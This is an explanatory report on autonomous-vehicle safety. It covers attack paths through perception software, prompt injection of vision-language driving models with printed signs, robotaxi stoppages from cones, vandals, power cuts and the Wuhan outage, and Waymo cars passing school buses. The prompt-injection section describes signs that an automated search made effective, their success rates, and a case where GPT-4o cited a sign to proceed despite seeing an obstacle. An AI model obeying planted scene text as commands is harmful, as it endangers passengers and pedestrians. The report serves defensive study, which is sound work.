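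An attack that worked on a simpler test system can fail because of details in the driving software. Apollo uses a neural network to predict another vehicle's path only when that vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. It may also skip prediction for an object that hardly moves. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that the software predicts the car will drive off. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would make no prediction for the parked car, so the attack would fail against Apollo.

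How dangerous an error is also depends on the car's surroundings. A false obstacle straight ahead or a large error in the car's estimate of its own position is dangerous on most roads, while a misread sign, a late detection or a wrong prediction causes a crash only if other road users happen to be in the wrong place. Position errors also affect more of the system than most other errors do, because detection, prediction and planning all use the position estimate.

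Most studies report how often an attack fools one component, which is an upper limit on how often the attack affects the car through that component. The true rate could be far lower, and measuring the difference requires a test on a complete system.

### Twelve paths that researchers had overlooked

Zhang and colleagues also list 12 paths in the graphs that no published attack had used. Some carry a known error to another sensor, and some combine attacks on two sensors so that fusion no longer protects the car. Others rely on small errors that grow as they pass through tracking and prediction, or on a series of different attacks over a longer period.

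The team tried three of these paths on recorded driving data, using research models for detection, tracking and prediction.

- A nearby car's label switched to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's history and started again, which left the system with no prediction of where the car was going.
- The lidar data arrived one second late. The combined camera and lidar detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
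- The car's estimate of its own position was wrong by less than a metre. The prediction software then expected another vehicle to accelerate towards it.

No car drove in these demonstrations, and the team chose cases that showed the problem. The demonstrations are still useful to safety engineers because all three errors can occur by chance. Detectors sometimes change how they classify an object, overloaded computers deliver data late, and a position error of under a metre is plausible between tall buildings. Engineers who test each module separately could miss all three, since each initial error is small and the harm appears two or three modules later.

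### Checks on the graphs

Fifteen researchers in vehicle security each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct on each of six aspects, including the propagation paths and their conditions, but only 53% were satisfied with how it handled uncertainty. Nearly three quarters thought an expert could draw such a graph for a familiar paper in under an hour. Because the reviewers judged the graphs against the papers, a graph they rated correct could still be wrong about a real car.

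Zhang and colleagues also had language models draw the graphs from the papers' text. Every graph that GPT-5 Thinking drew contained a complete chain from attack to physical effect. Between 65% and 70% had no structural errors, and most of the rest had one or two. The model seldom caught mistakes in graphs that people had drawn. The researchers graded the output themselves and recommend using it as a first draft for an expert to check. Newer models may do better, but a missing condition would still be easy to overlook because the graph looks complete without it.

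### Replacing the attacker with fog or dirt

A safety engineer can keep most of a graph and change only its starting node. The table shows this with illustrative entries for a lidar that fails to detect a vehicle ahead.

| Part of the graph | Someone aims a laser at the lidar | Mud covers part of the lidar | Fog scatters the pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Medium or high | Low | Low |
| Continuity | High while the aim holds | High until someone cleans it | High until the fog clears |
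| Fusion | The camera usually still sees the vehicle | The camera usually still sees the vehicle | The camera may miss it too |
| Tracking | Fills in brief gaps | Cannot fill in a lasting gap | May never start a track |
| Physical effect | Collision | Collision | Collision |
| What the engineer must estimate | How feasible the attack is | How often the sensor gets dirty | How often the car drives in fog |

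Mud and fog disturb lidar readings continuously across frames, which is one of the hardest things for an attacker to achieve. The tracker that rejected nearly all random noise gives little protection here, because mud hides the same part of the view in frame after frame.

For natural causes of lidar error, such as mud, the engineer should replace the precision rating with an estimate of how often the error falls somewhere that matters. Low precision makes an attack less of a threat because the attacker can't choose where the error will appear. But over millions of kilometres, mud will sometimes cover the part of the view that contains a pedestrian.

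Engineers also have to convert the condition on each link into a probability that takes the original cause into account. Suppose the camera misses 1% of vehicles overall, but half of those that the lidar misses in fog. An engineer who used the 1% figure would underestimate the chance of both sensors failing in fog by a factor of 50. The graph makes this mistake easier to spot because it links fog to both sensors, but mud on the lidar to only one.

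This analysis assumes that the car has separate modules for detection, tracking, prediction and planning. Zhang and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving models. A single network of this kind may have no explicit track or list of objects to inspect, so most of the graph's error nodes would not correspond to anything in it. An engineer can still add fog or false points to the input and measure whether the car brakes, but can't use the graph to find where in the network the error grew or what might have stopped it.

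## Driving models that obey text in the scene

Driving systems learn from recorded examples, but some situations are too rare to provide many. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are still clear. A system that looks only for free space might drive past it. Developers therefore add vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text together and can answer questions about them. These models have general knowledge from their training, including what a fire is and why a car should keep away from it.

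Vision-language models can also fail in a new way because they can read. Stickers that exploit image recognition make a network mistake one sign for another, but a vision-language model can read a sign correctly and then treat its words as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which a model carries out a command contained in text it should handle as information. If a car uses such a model, a stranger's words on any poster or van door in view can cross a trust boundary.

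### Signs written as commands

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on drones and driving systems. Their attacker cannot touch the vehicle or break into its software, but can put a printed sign or a removable display where the camera will see it. The attacker has only black-box access to the model, but can query it in advance and knows the vehicle's task and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Knowledge of the system prompt is the most generous of these assumptions. Burbano and colleagues say that product documents or leaks often reveal such prompts, but a robotaxi company has little reason to publish its own.

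To find effective signs, the team ran an automated search that tried different wordings and appearances on the model and kept what worked across many images.

The main driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images and then picks an action, such as braking or turning left. The team edited signs into recorded street photographs, so no vehicle moved, even in simulation. With GPT-4o, the signs produced the attacker's chosen action in 81.8% of cases, and the rate was almost the same on photographs not used in the search. InternVL, a smaller open model, chose the attacker's action in 51% of the new photographs, but it also chose that action in 33% of them when there was no sign, compared with 2% for GPT-4o.

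The team then printed signs and tested them on a small robotic car with another car parked in its path. The correct command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model told the car to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the parked car | Sign to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The paper's headline figure of at least 87% therefore applies only to GPT-4o. The team tested on photographs, taken from different positions and in different light, so the percentages count wrong commands, not collisions. A vehicle acted on the model's answers throughout in only one test, a drone simulation. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but a sign on the other roof diverted it in 92% of runs.

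DriveLM still stopped for pedestrians on the crossing when an attacker held up a sign reading "Go Onward" or one reading "Proceed", although the "Proceed" sign worked after the team changed its colours. A person who improvises a sign at the kerb may therefore have much less success than these percentages suggest.

In one robotic car test, GPT-4o wrote in its explanation that the car might hit something if it moved forward, and then cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe. A lidar reading would not have corrected this error, because the model had already identified the obstacle.

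A driving model that states the wrong decision may still plan the right path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) examined research models that produce both a stated decision and a planned path, and found that the two often conflict. For one model, MindDrive, the stated speed decision matched an expert driver's in 33% of frames, while the planned path matched in 71%. A sign could change such a model's stated decision without changing its path. It could also change only the path, which a monitor that checks only the stated decision would miss.

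Malicious text can also leave the car without a plan. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) altered the model's written prompt instead of the scene. The malicious prompts caused their version of OpenEMMA, a research driving model, to produce no valid path in 2,490 of 5,689 frames. A car that depended on such a model would need a minimal risk manoeuvre that works without it.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently. But *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested misleading text on models for wearable cameras, found that stronger reasoning did not necessarily make a model more resistant.

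### Text that a car must follow

A car can't avoid the problem by ignoring all text. It should follow a "TURN RIGHT" sign at a roadblock but ignore one that directs customers to a car park. If someone has put up the sign to send cars over a cliff, following it could be fatal. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples to explain "trust boundary confusion". The image shows the words but doesn't reliably show who put them there or with what authority.

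Here, "fail-open" means that a model follows misleading text, and "fail-closed" means that it ignores text it should have followed. Safety engineers may find "fail-closed" confusing because "closed" often suggests the cautious outcome, whereas a car that fails closed in this sense drives past a "Road Closed" sign.

Most of the team's tests involved image editing and household robots, not driving. In the image-editing tests, the user asked for a change to a picture that contained text. The text was either helpful (a copyright warning or a request not to edit) or misleading (an instruction to do a different task). The table shows how often each model followed the text, with and without the team's proposed defence.

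| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Helpful text, no defence | Misleading text, with defence | Helpful text, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without the defence, GPT-5 ignored nearly all the text, including the warnings, so counting only successful attacks makes it look like the safest model. A test of a driving model therefore has to measure both how often it obeys attack text and how often it ignores warnings.

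GPT-4o followed misleading text far less often in Chang and colleagues' tests than in Burbano's driving test. The tasks differ, and Chang and colleagues did not use a search to find their text. They also point out that earlier studies mostly asked the model a question about the scene, whereas in their own tests the model had an explicit instruction from the user that competed with the text.

The defence divides the work among three calls to a model:

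1. An observer lists all the text and symbols in the image, without acting on them.
2. A judge compares them with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules for the setting, and labels them helpful or misleading.
3. A planner follows the text if the judge accepts it, and otherwise follows the user.

The observer and the judge are both necessary. For Gemini, the observer alone raised the success rate of misleading text from 5.5% to 36%, because it drew the planner's attention to the text without assessing it. The judge alone lowered the rate to 0.4%, but the model then followed almost no helpful text either. A simpler defence, which removed any text that looked like an instruction, reduced the success rates of both misleading and helpful text to zero for GPT-4o.

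The evidence for driving consists of two edited street scenes. In one, the user said to drive ahead and a billboard read "TURN RIGHT". The unprotected model turned, and the protected one drove on. In the other, the unprotected model drove past a "Road Closed" sign and the protected one stopped. Two successes are too few to show how often the judge would be right on real streets.

The design also has weaknesses that matter more in a car than in a photo editor. If each call took half a second, three would take 1.5 seconds, and a car at 30 mph covers about 20 metres in that time. The judge is also a language model, and its input includes the attacker's words, copied out by the observer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that text claiming the task is already complete remains a threat for this reason. When the judge accepts a text, the planner ignores the user's instruction altogether, so a single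 mistake by the judge lets the sign alone direct the car.

### Which security measures work on a public road

Software engineers usually prevent injection by separating data from commands, so that nothing in the data can run as an instruction. This can work for a robot with a narrow job. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes in front of models that plan how to sort fruit and vegetables. Masking all text in the image stopped every attack, although they warn that it may impair tasks that require reading labels. Driving also requires reading, and a car that masked text would miss diversion notices and handwritten warnings. Burbano and colleagues argue that it would also lose much of the benefit of having the model.

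A less drastic rule would let text make the car more cautious but never less, so "Road Closed" could stop it but "Proceed" could not start it. This would have defeated the signs on the robotic car, but it would let anyone stop traffic with a handwritten sign. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied the spoken equivalent by adding false safety warnings to what a simulated home robot heard. The warnings halted it in up to 98.3% of trials, depending on the condition. They tried seven sets of defensive instructions, and every set that made the attacks less effective also made the robot less responsive to real hazards.

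Their results suggest that checking a warning against the scene helps. The robot stopped in only 2% of trials when falsely warned that a child was approaching, which its camera could contradict, but in 11% when falsely warned that a motor was overheating, which the camera could not show. A car could likewise look for barriers or stationary traffic near a "Road Closed" sign. But it couldn't check a notice about a collapsed bridge around the next bend, and ignoring a true warning would be most dangerous in such cases.

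Authentication, or checking who sent a message, works when the legitimate senders are known in advance. A smart speaker, for example, can accept only the voices of one household. Burbano and colleagues point out that a public street has no fixed list of legitimate senders, since a police officer, a road worker or a passer-by at a crash may all have good reason to direct a car. A digital feed of official roadworks could confirm some signs, and remote staff could give a second opinion on others. But the car cannot ignore a sign just because nobody has confirmed it, since the sign may still be genuine.

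Limiting what any one input can change is the measure that transfers best. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a research design in which a vision-language model looks at the road ahead and chooses from fixed lists: three road surfaces, three kinds of weather, day or night, and three levels of lighting. Other software converts the answer into safety limits for the car. The design uses categories because language models are less reliable with exact numbers, but the categories also restrict an attacker. Whatever text is on a sign, the model can return only 54 combinations, none of which is a driving command such as "turn left". At worst, a sign could make the car treat an icy road as dry, which is still dangerous.

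A separate check on the planned path limits the damage further. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes one that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Such a check should reject a path into a parked car whatever the cause, including a billboard that nobody meant as an attack. It is less useful against a needless stop or a turn into an empty street, since these stay within physical limits and may be legal.

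### The role of these models in robotaxis

Waymo's cars use a vision-language model differently from DriveLM. The model, which Waymo trained with the help of Google's general-purpose model Gemini, runs beside a faster network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. Both feed a third component that generates the car's path. The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so the fleet uses smaller ones trained to reproduce their behaviour. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which draws on an interview with Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, describes the same arrangement in the commercial fleet.

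In August 2026 Waymo said that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, and that its model supplies "hints" about meaning. A misleading sign could cause a collision only if it changed those hints, the hints changed the path, and the new path passed the final check. Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models without driving-specific training, so their success rates do not apply to this system. Neither of Waymo's posts reports a test with misleading text, so they don't show that its cars are immune. Waymo says that its final check includes reasoning inspired by generative AI. If that reasoning uses text in the scene, the check may be less independent than the description suggests.

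Other companies are developing end-to-end systems, which leave less room for limits between reading text and steering. They include Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). However, Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a separate safety subsystem.

The Chinese car maker XPeng has built a robotaxi whose model goes from images to driving decisions without first translating the scene into language, according to techAU's *XPENG’s first mass-produced Level 4 Robotaxi rolls off the production line*. This design removes the written decision that an attack like CHAI targets, but words in the image could still influence the car's path. XPeng planned to begin driverless demonstration rides in some areas by the end of 2026, ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026) reports.

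Models that reason in words may become more common in robotaxis. Nvidia has published Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that produces a path and a written explanation. Nvidia suggests using the model away from the road, to train or assess other models and to label recordings, or as a starting point for a developer's own system. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 cars in Europe, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027. If the version in those cars stays close to the published model, an attacker could test signs on their own copy, and the knowledge factor in a threat analysis would score 0. Bolt's engineers could run the same tests before the cars carry passengers.

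## Robotaxis stopped by cones, crowds and system failures

A traffic cone can stop a robotaxi, without a laser or a computer-designed sign. In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel disabled dozens of driverless cars in San Francisco by putting cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two members who ran into the road, placed a cone, made sure the car was empty and left on electric bicycles. The car flashed its lights and stood still until somebody came to remove the cone.

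The group was protesting the use of the city as a testing ground. Others have since stopped cars for different reasons, sometimes with people inside.

### What it takes to stop a car

In January 2026 a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and threatened to kill its three passengers for giving money to a robot. Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while someone stood near it. The car drove off after about six minutes, when cheering bystanders distracted the man and he stepped back. In May 2026 two vandals shattered the windscreen of another Waymo while its passenger, Sherman Watson, sat in the front. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson spent about ten minutes unable to sound the horn or get the company to move the car.

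| Who | Goal | Means | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Street Rebel, San Francisco, 2023 | Protest and publicity | A cone on the bonnet | Seconds |
| Man in San Francisco, January 2026 | To threaten people who use robotaxis | Standing beside the car and hitting it | 6 minutes |
| Two vandals in San Francisco, May 2026 | Unknown | Hitting the car and breaking the windscreen | 10 minutes |
| Five men in Los Angeles, May 2025 | Apparently robbery | Surrounding the car on electric bicycles | 5 minutes |
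| Man in Denver, autumn 2026 | Unknown | His own car in front, cones around the robotaxi, then eggs | Not reported |

All of these people knew only that the car would stop, and they score 0 for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge and equipment in the five-factor table for attack feasibility. Opportunity adds at most one point, because robotaxis drive past all day. In the earlier example, the first person to mislead a car with false satellite signals scored 34. Most research papers assume an attacker closer to that person, one who has studied a perception model and wants the car to crash.

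The legal risk can also be small. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* reports that Waymo attributes at least 30 incidents to the Denver man and sought charges over seven. Prosecutors declined to charge him because they saw no damage. Cuthbertson puts the cleaning cost at $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, but Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) and Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* give about $2,000 for all the incidents together. The risk is greater when vehicles are damaged. San Francisco police arrested a man in 2025 over four alleged attacks on Waymos, and he faced felony charges.

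### Why caution can be exploited

A driverless car yields to a person in its way, may pause to ask remote staff about a confusing scene, and performs a minimal risk manoeuvre if it cannot continue safely. Anyone who can create one of these situations can use the car's safety response to stop it, which counts as denial of service in STRIDE.

Neither Waymo nor Cruise, the other company operating in San Francisco in 2023, answered a reporter's questions about why cones stopped their cars. Cuthbertson says the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car cannot pass. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, found that harmless objects also caused abrupt stops in open-source driving software. He told NPR, the American public radio network, that developers can make the software as conservative as possible because safety violations are so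 serious.

A website under a denial-of-service attack can block the computers that flood it with requests, but a car must not run over a pedestrian, even a hostile one. This is why Waymo refused to move the car in January. Letting passengers take over would create another danger, since a frightened or drunk rider might drive into somebody. Many robotaxis let riders end a trip early, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* recommends Waymo's "Pull Over" command for a car that is driving badly, but the command doesn't help when the car has already stopped and somebody is trying to open the door.

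Some passengers preferred the robotaxi anyway. The rider in Los Angeles told Griffith that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet, while the Waymo stayed locked and its cameras recorded the men. Staying put may often be the better response to an attacker who cannot get in, but the car would need to respond differently to one about to break a window, and it has no obvious way to tell them apart.

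### The pedestrian's game of chicken

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to predict part of this problem. He treated an encounter between a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side does best if the other gives way, but both lose badly if neither does.

The payoffs below are invented. Each pair lists the pedestrian's payoff first and the driver's second. One point represents a small amount of time gained or lost.

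| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If *q* is the chance that the car keeps going, then:

value of crossing = (1 − *q*) × 1 − 100*q* = 1 − 101*q*

value of waiting = −*q*

Crossing is better when *q* is below 1%. If a human driver would fail to stop 5% of the time, crossing is worth about −4 and the pedestrian waits. If a robotaxi always stops, crossing is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, so the pedestrian crosses every time. Millard-Ball concludes that pedestrians will be able to act "with impunity" around such cars. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also finds that this disadvantage could slow the cars in cities and hold back their adoption.

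The argument assumes that people can recognise a driverless car. Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to be careful at first because they would be unsure which cars were driverless, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*. Today's robotaxis are easy to spot, because most have bulky sensors and many display the company's name. Other road users can also exploit a driverless car's caution. In Wuhan, a couple on a motorcycle swerved in front of a driverless cab and made it brake hard, according to Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024).

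A developer could respond with a more assertive planner, but it will deter pedestrians only if the car sometimes fails to stop. Suppose *q* rises to 2%, which is enough to make a careful pedestrian wait. Some people will still step out, such as a child or somebody looking at a phone. If one person in 1,000 does so, a million encounters will include 1,000 such people, and the car will keep going towards 20 of them. The cautious planner would have stopped for all 1,000, but it would also have given way to anyone else who chose to walk out.

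Deterrence works even less well against someone who wants the car to stop. If stopping it is worth *B* points instead of 1, stepping out is worthwhile as long as *q* is below *B* / (*B* + 99). For a protester with *B* = 10, the limit is about 9%. A planner tuned to discourage impatient pedestrians would therefore not discourage the protester, and making it aggressive enough to discourage both would endanger everyone else. Someone who leaves a cone in the road risks nothing, which changes the payoffs again.

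A more assertive real planner usually accepts smaller gaps or edges forward, which raises the risk of hitting someone by less than the example suggests. SFist observes that Waymo's cars have become somewhat more aggressive and human-like but remain very cautious near crossings. Too much caution also causes injuries. Engadget, citing an investigation by TechCrunch, says that sudden braking, often in response to debris that was not there, was the most common cause of injury to people testing autonomous vehicles.

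A car more willing to drive past cones would likewise be harder to trap, but more likely to enter roadworks. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports one passenger's account of this happening on a Californian highway in May 2026. He says his Waymo "went through the cones" and sped up. Nobody has shown that more assertive planning caused this, but a developer who taught cars to ignore cones would risk the same error.

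### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe. The power cut led to so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for staff to reply.

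*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator, gives the best figures, quoted from data that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 manual retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks. Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed records, so the lengths of the other stoppages are not public.

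A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 reported incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but cautions that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut using its records. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55. The suspension stopped new trips, but stranded cars still had to get off the streets.

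Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose remote staff can answer 70 requests a minute and normally receive 40. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait more than four minutes. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stopped that the rest send no more than 70 requests a minute.

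Smith, a legal scholar, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor management of the queue could make delays even longer. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith also questions whether a pause in a live lane where a human driver would not have stopped should count as a minimal risk condition, the safe state that the fallback should reach.

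Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". In March 2026 it told city officials that it had also revised its response to power cuts and improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers. It did not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" alerts directly into its software. From July 2026 a state law requires robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

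Fewer requests to remote staff should mean shorter queues, but they also leave more decisions at dark junctions to the car's software. The effect on safety depends on how many mistakes the staff used to catch, a figure Waymo has not published.

The new software also addresses only one of several causes of mass stoppages. On 4 July 2026, Waymos again blocked streets in San Francisco as crowds gathered for fireworks, although there was no power cut. Barmann reports that the city's mayor said the cars struggled with the growing numbers of vehicles and pedestrians and got stuck in traffic lanes. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that some had run out of charge. Waymo pointed to other large events that its cars had served successfully.

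### The Wuhan stoppage

Less is known about the stoppage in Wuhan, in central China. From 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there received reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped in the road. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped, according to GDN Online. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that some cars stood in the main lanes of an expressway for over half an hour. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

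Police preliminarily blamed a "system failure". One passenger said his car's screen promised help within five minutes, but none had come after ten, and customer service told him there was a network fault. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suspected that a cloud communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop" in each car. These explanations are guesses, as Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed by September 2026, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

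Regulators responded by freezing new robotaxi permits across China in April and ordering a safety review. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that permits resumed after the review ended in late June, and that residents saw Baidu's cars in Wuhan again from early July, some with safety drivers. By August, passengers could book rides in some outer districts, away from the busiest streets. A narrower operational design domain limits the disruption if the cars stop again, but it does not prevent another stoppage if the cause was a shared network or cloud service.

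### A safe stop for one car and for a fleet

A safety engineer looking at one car would find little to worry about in most of these stops. In an illustrative HARA, an unnecessary stop on a slow city street might rate S1 for severity, E4 for exposure and C1 for controllability. These add up to 6, which gives QM, meaning ordinary quality processes suffice. The same stop on an expressway might rate S3, E4 and C2, which add up to 9 and give level C, so the result depends heavily on where the car stops. But none of the three ratings changes if 99 other cars stop at the same moment, or if an ambulance is behind them.

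Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several things that would otherwise fail separately. They routinely look for shared parts inside a vehicle, such as a power supply that feeds both the main brake computer and its backup, but in San Francisco, and probably in Wuhan, the shared part was outside the car.

Statistics for individual cars can hide failures that stop many cars at once. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each get stuck independently 0.1% of the time, one car is stuck on average at any moment, and 100 would practically never be stuck together. If a network failure also stops the whole fleet for one hour a year, each car's stuck time rises only to about 0.11%, but all 1,000 cars are standing in traffic for that hour.

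Security engineers are more likely to find this, because they treat availability as a property to protect and can ask what would stop every car at once. A problem with the mobile network, the company's servers, a software update, the remote staff or the supply of charged batteries could do this. Any of these problems could happen by accident, and an attacker could cause some of them. Safe Street Rebel needed somebody beside every car to stop it with a cone, whereas a person who disabled a shared service could stop hundreds of cars remotely.

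The defences are mostly the same for accidents and attacks. A car that can leave the traffic lane on its own is less of an obstacle when the network fails, and a second communication link makes that failure less likely. The company can also simulate a surge of requests to see how many cars its staff can support. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to let cities test them in joint exercises. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That is about one for every 43 cars, which may be enough on an ordinary day but far too few when several hundred cars in one city need help at once.

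## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Remote staff can also give prompt but wrong answers. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question to an assistant in another state, who wrongly replied that the bus did not have its signals on. The car then drove past while children were boarding. Two months earlier, Waymo had updated its software because its cars kept passing stopped school buses.

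American school bus drivers turn on flashing red lights and extend a stop sign on a folding arm while children get on or off. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions has to wait because a child may be about to cross. School buses are a common sight, but edge cases arise from what happens around them, such as a hidden stop arm or a mistaken answer from staff.

### From the Atlanta video to the recall

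In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation on 17 October. According to the agency's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front and drove away down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off.

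NHTSA had a report of only this one incident, but it thought there had probably been others because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. The Austin Independent School District had documented 19 by late November. The district told NHTSA that in one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents.

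Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The driving software has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it moved the car on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed.

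Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a correction so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over waiting for a bus with active signals. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them, so the recall formally recorded the defect but required no further work.

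The Austin district complained that five violations had followed a letter it received from Waymo on 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may have had the old software, because Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so the five violations do not clearly show that the update failed. But the district's total reached 24 by mid-January, and unfinished installation cannot explain the violations after 17 November, including one on East Oltorf Street.

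### The morning of 12 January 2026

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, reconstructed this incident from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather and daylight, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction, and a turning lane with no barrier separates the two directions.

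The first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo coming the other way, in the eastbound through-lane nearer the middle of the road. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the other eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

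The fault Waymo had described in the recall does not explain this incident. The car stopped and did not move until the agent replied. Its software apparently detected that the signals might be on, but its confidence was too low to settle the question without the agent.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake. The passing traffic may have made the agent think the lights were off. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so they might not show up in a still image or over a poor video link. The prompt's wording may have contributed too, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. An agent could answer "No" to either question, and the prompt doesn't state that "No" will send the car past the bus. A prompt that asked only whether the red lights or stop arm were visible, and allowed "can't tell" as an answer, would be harder to misread.

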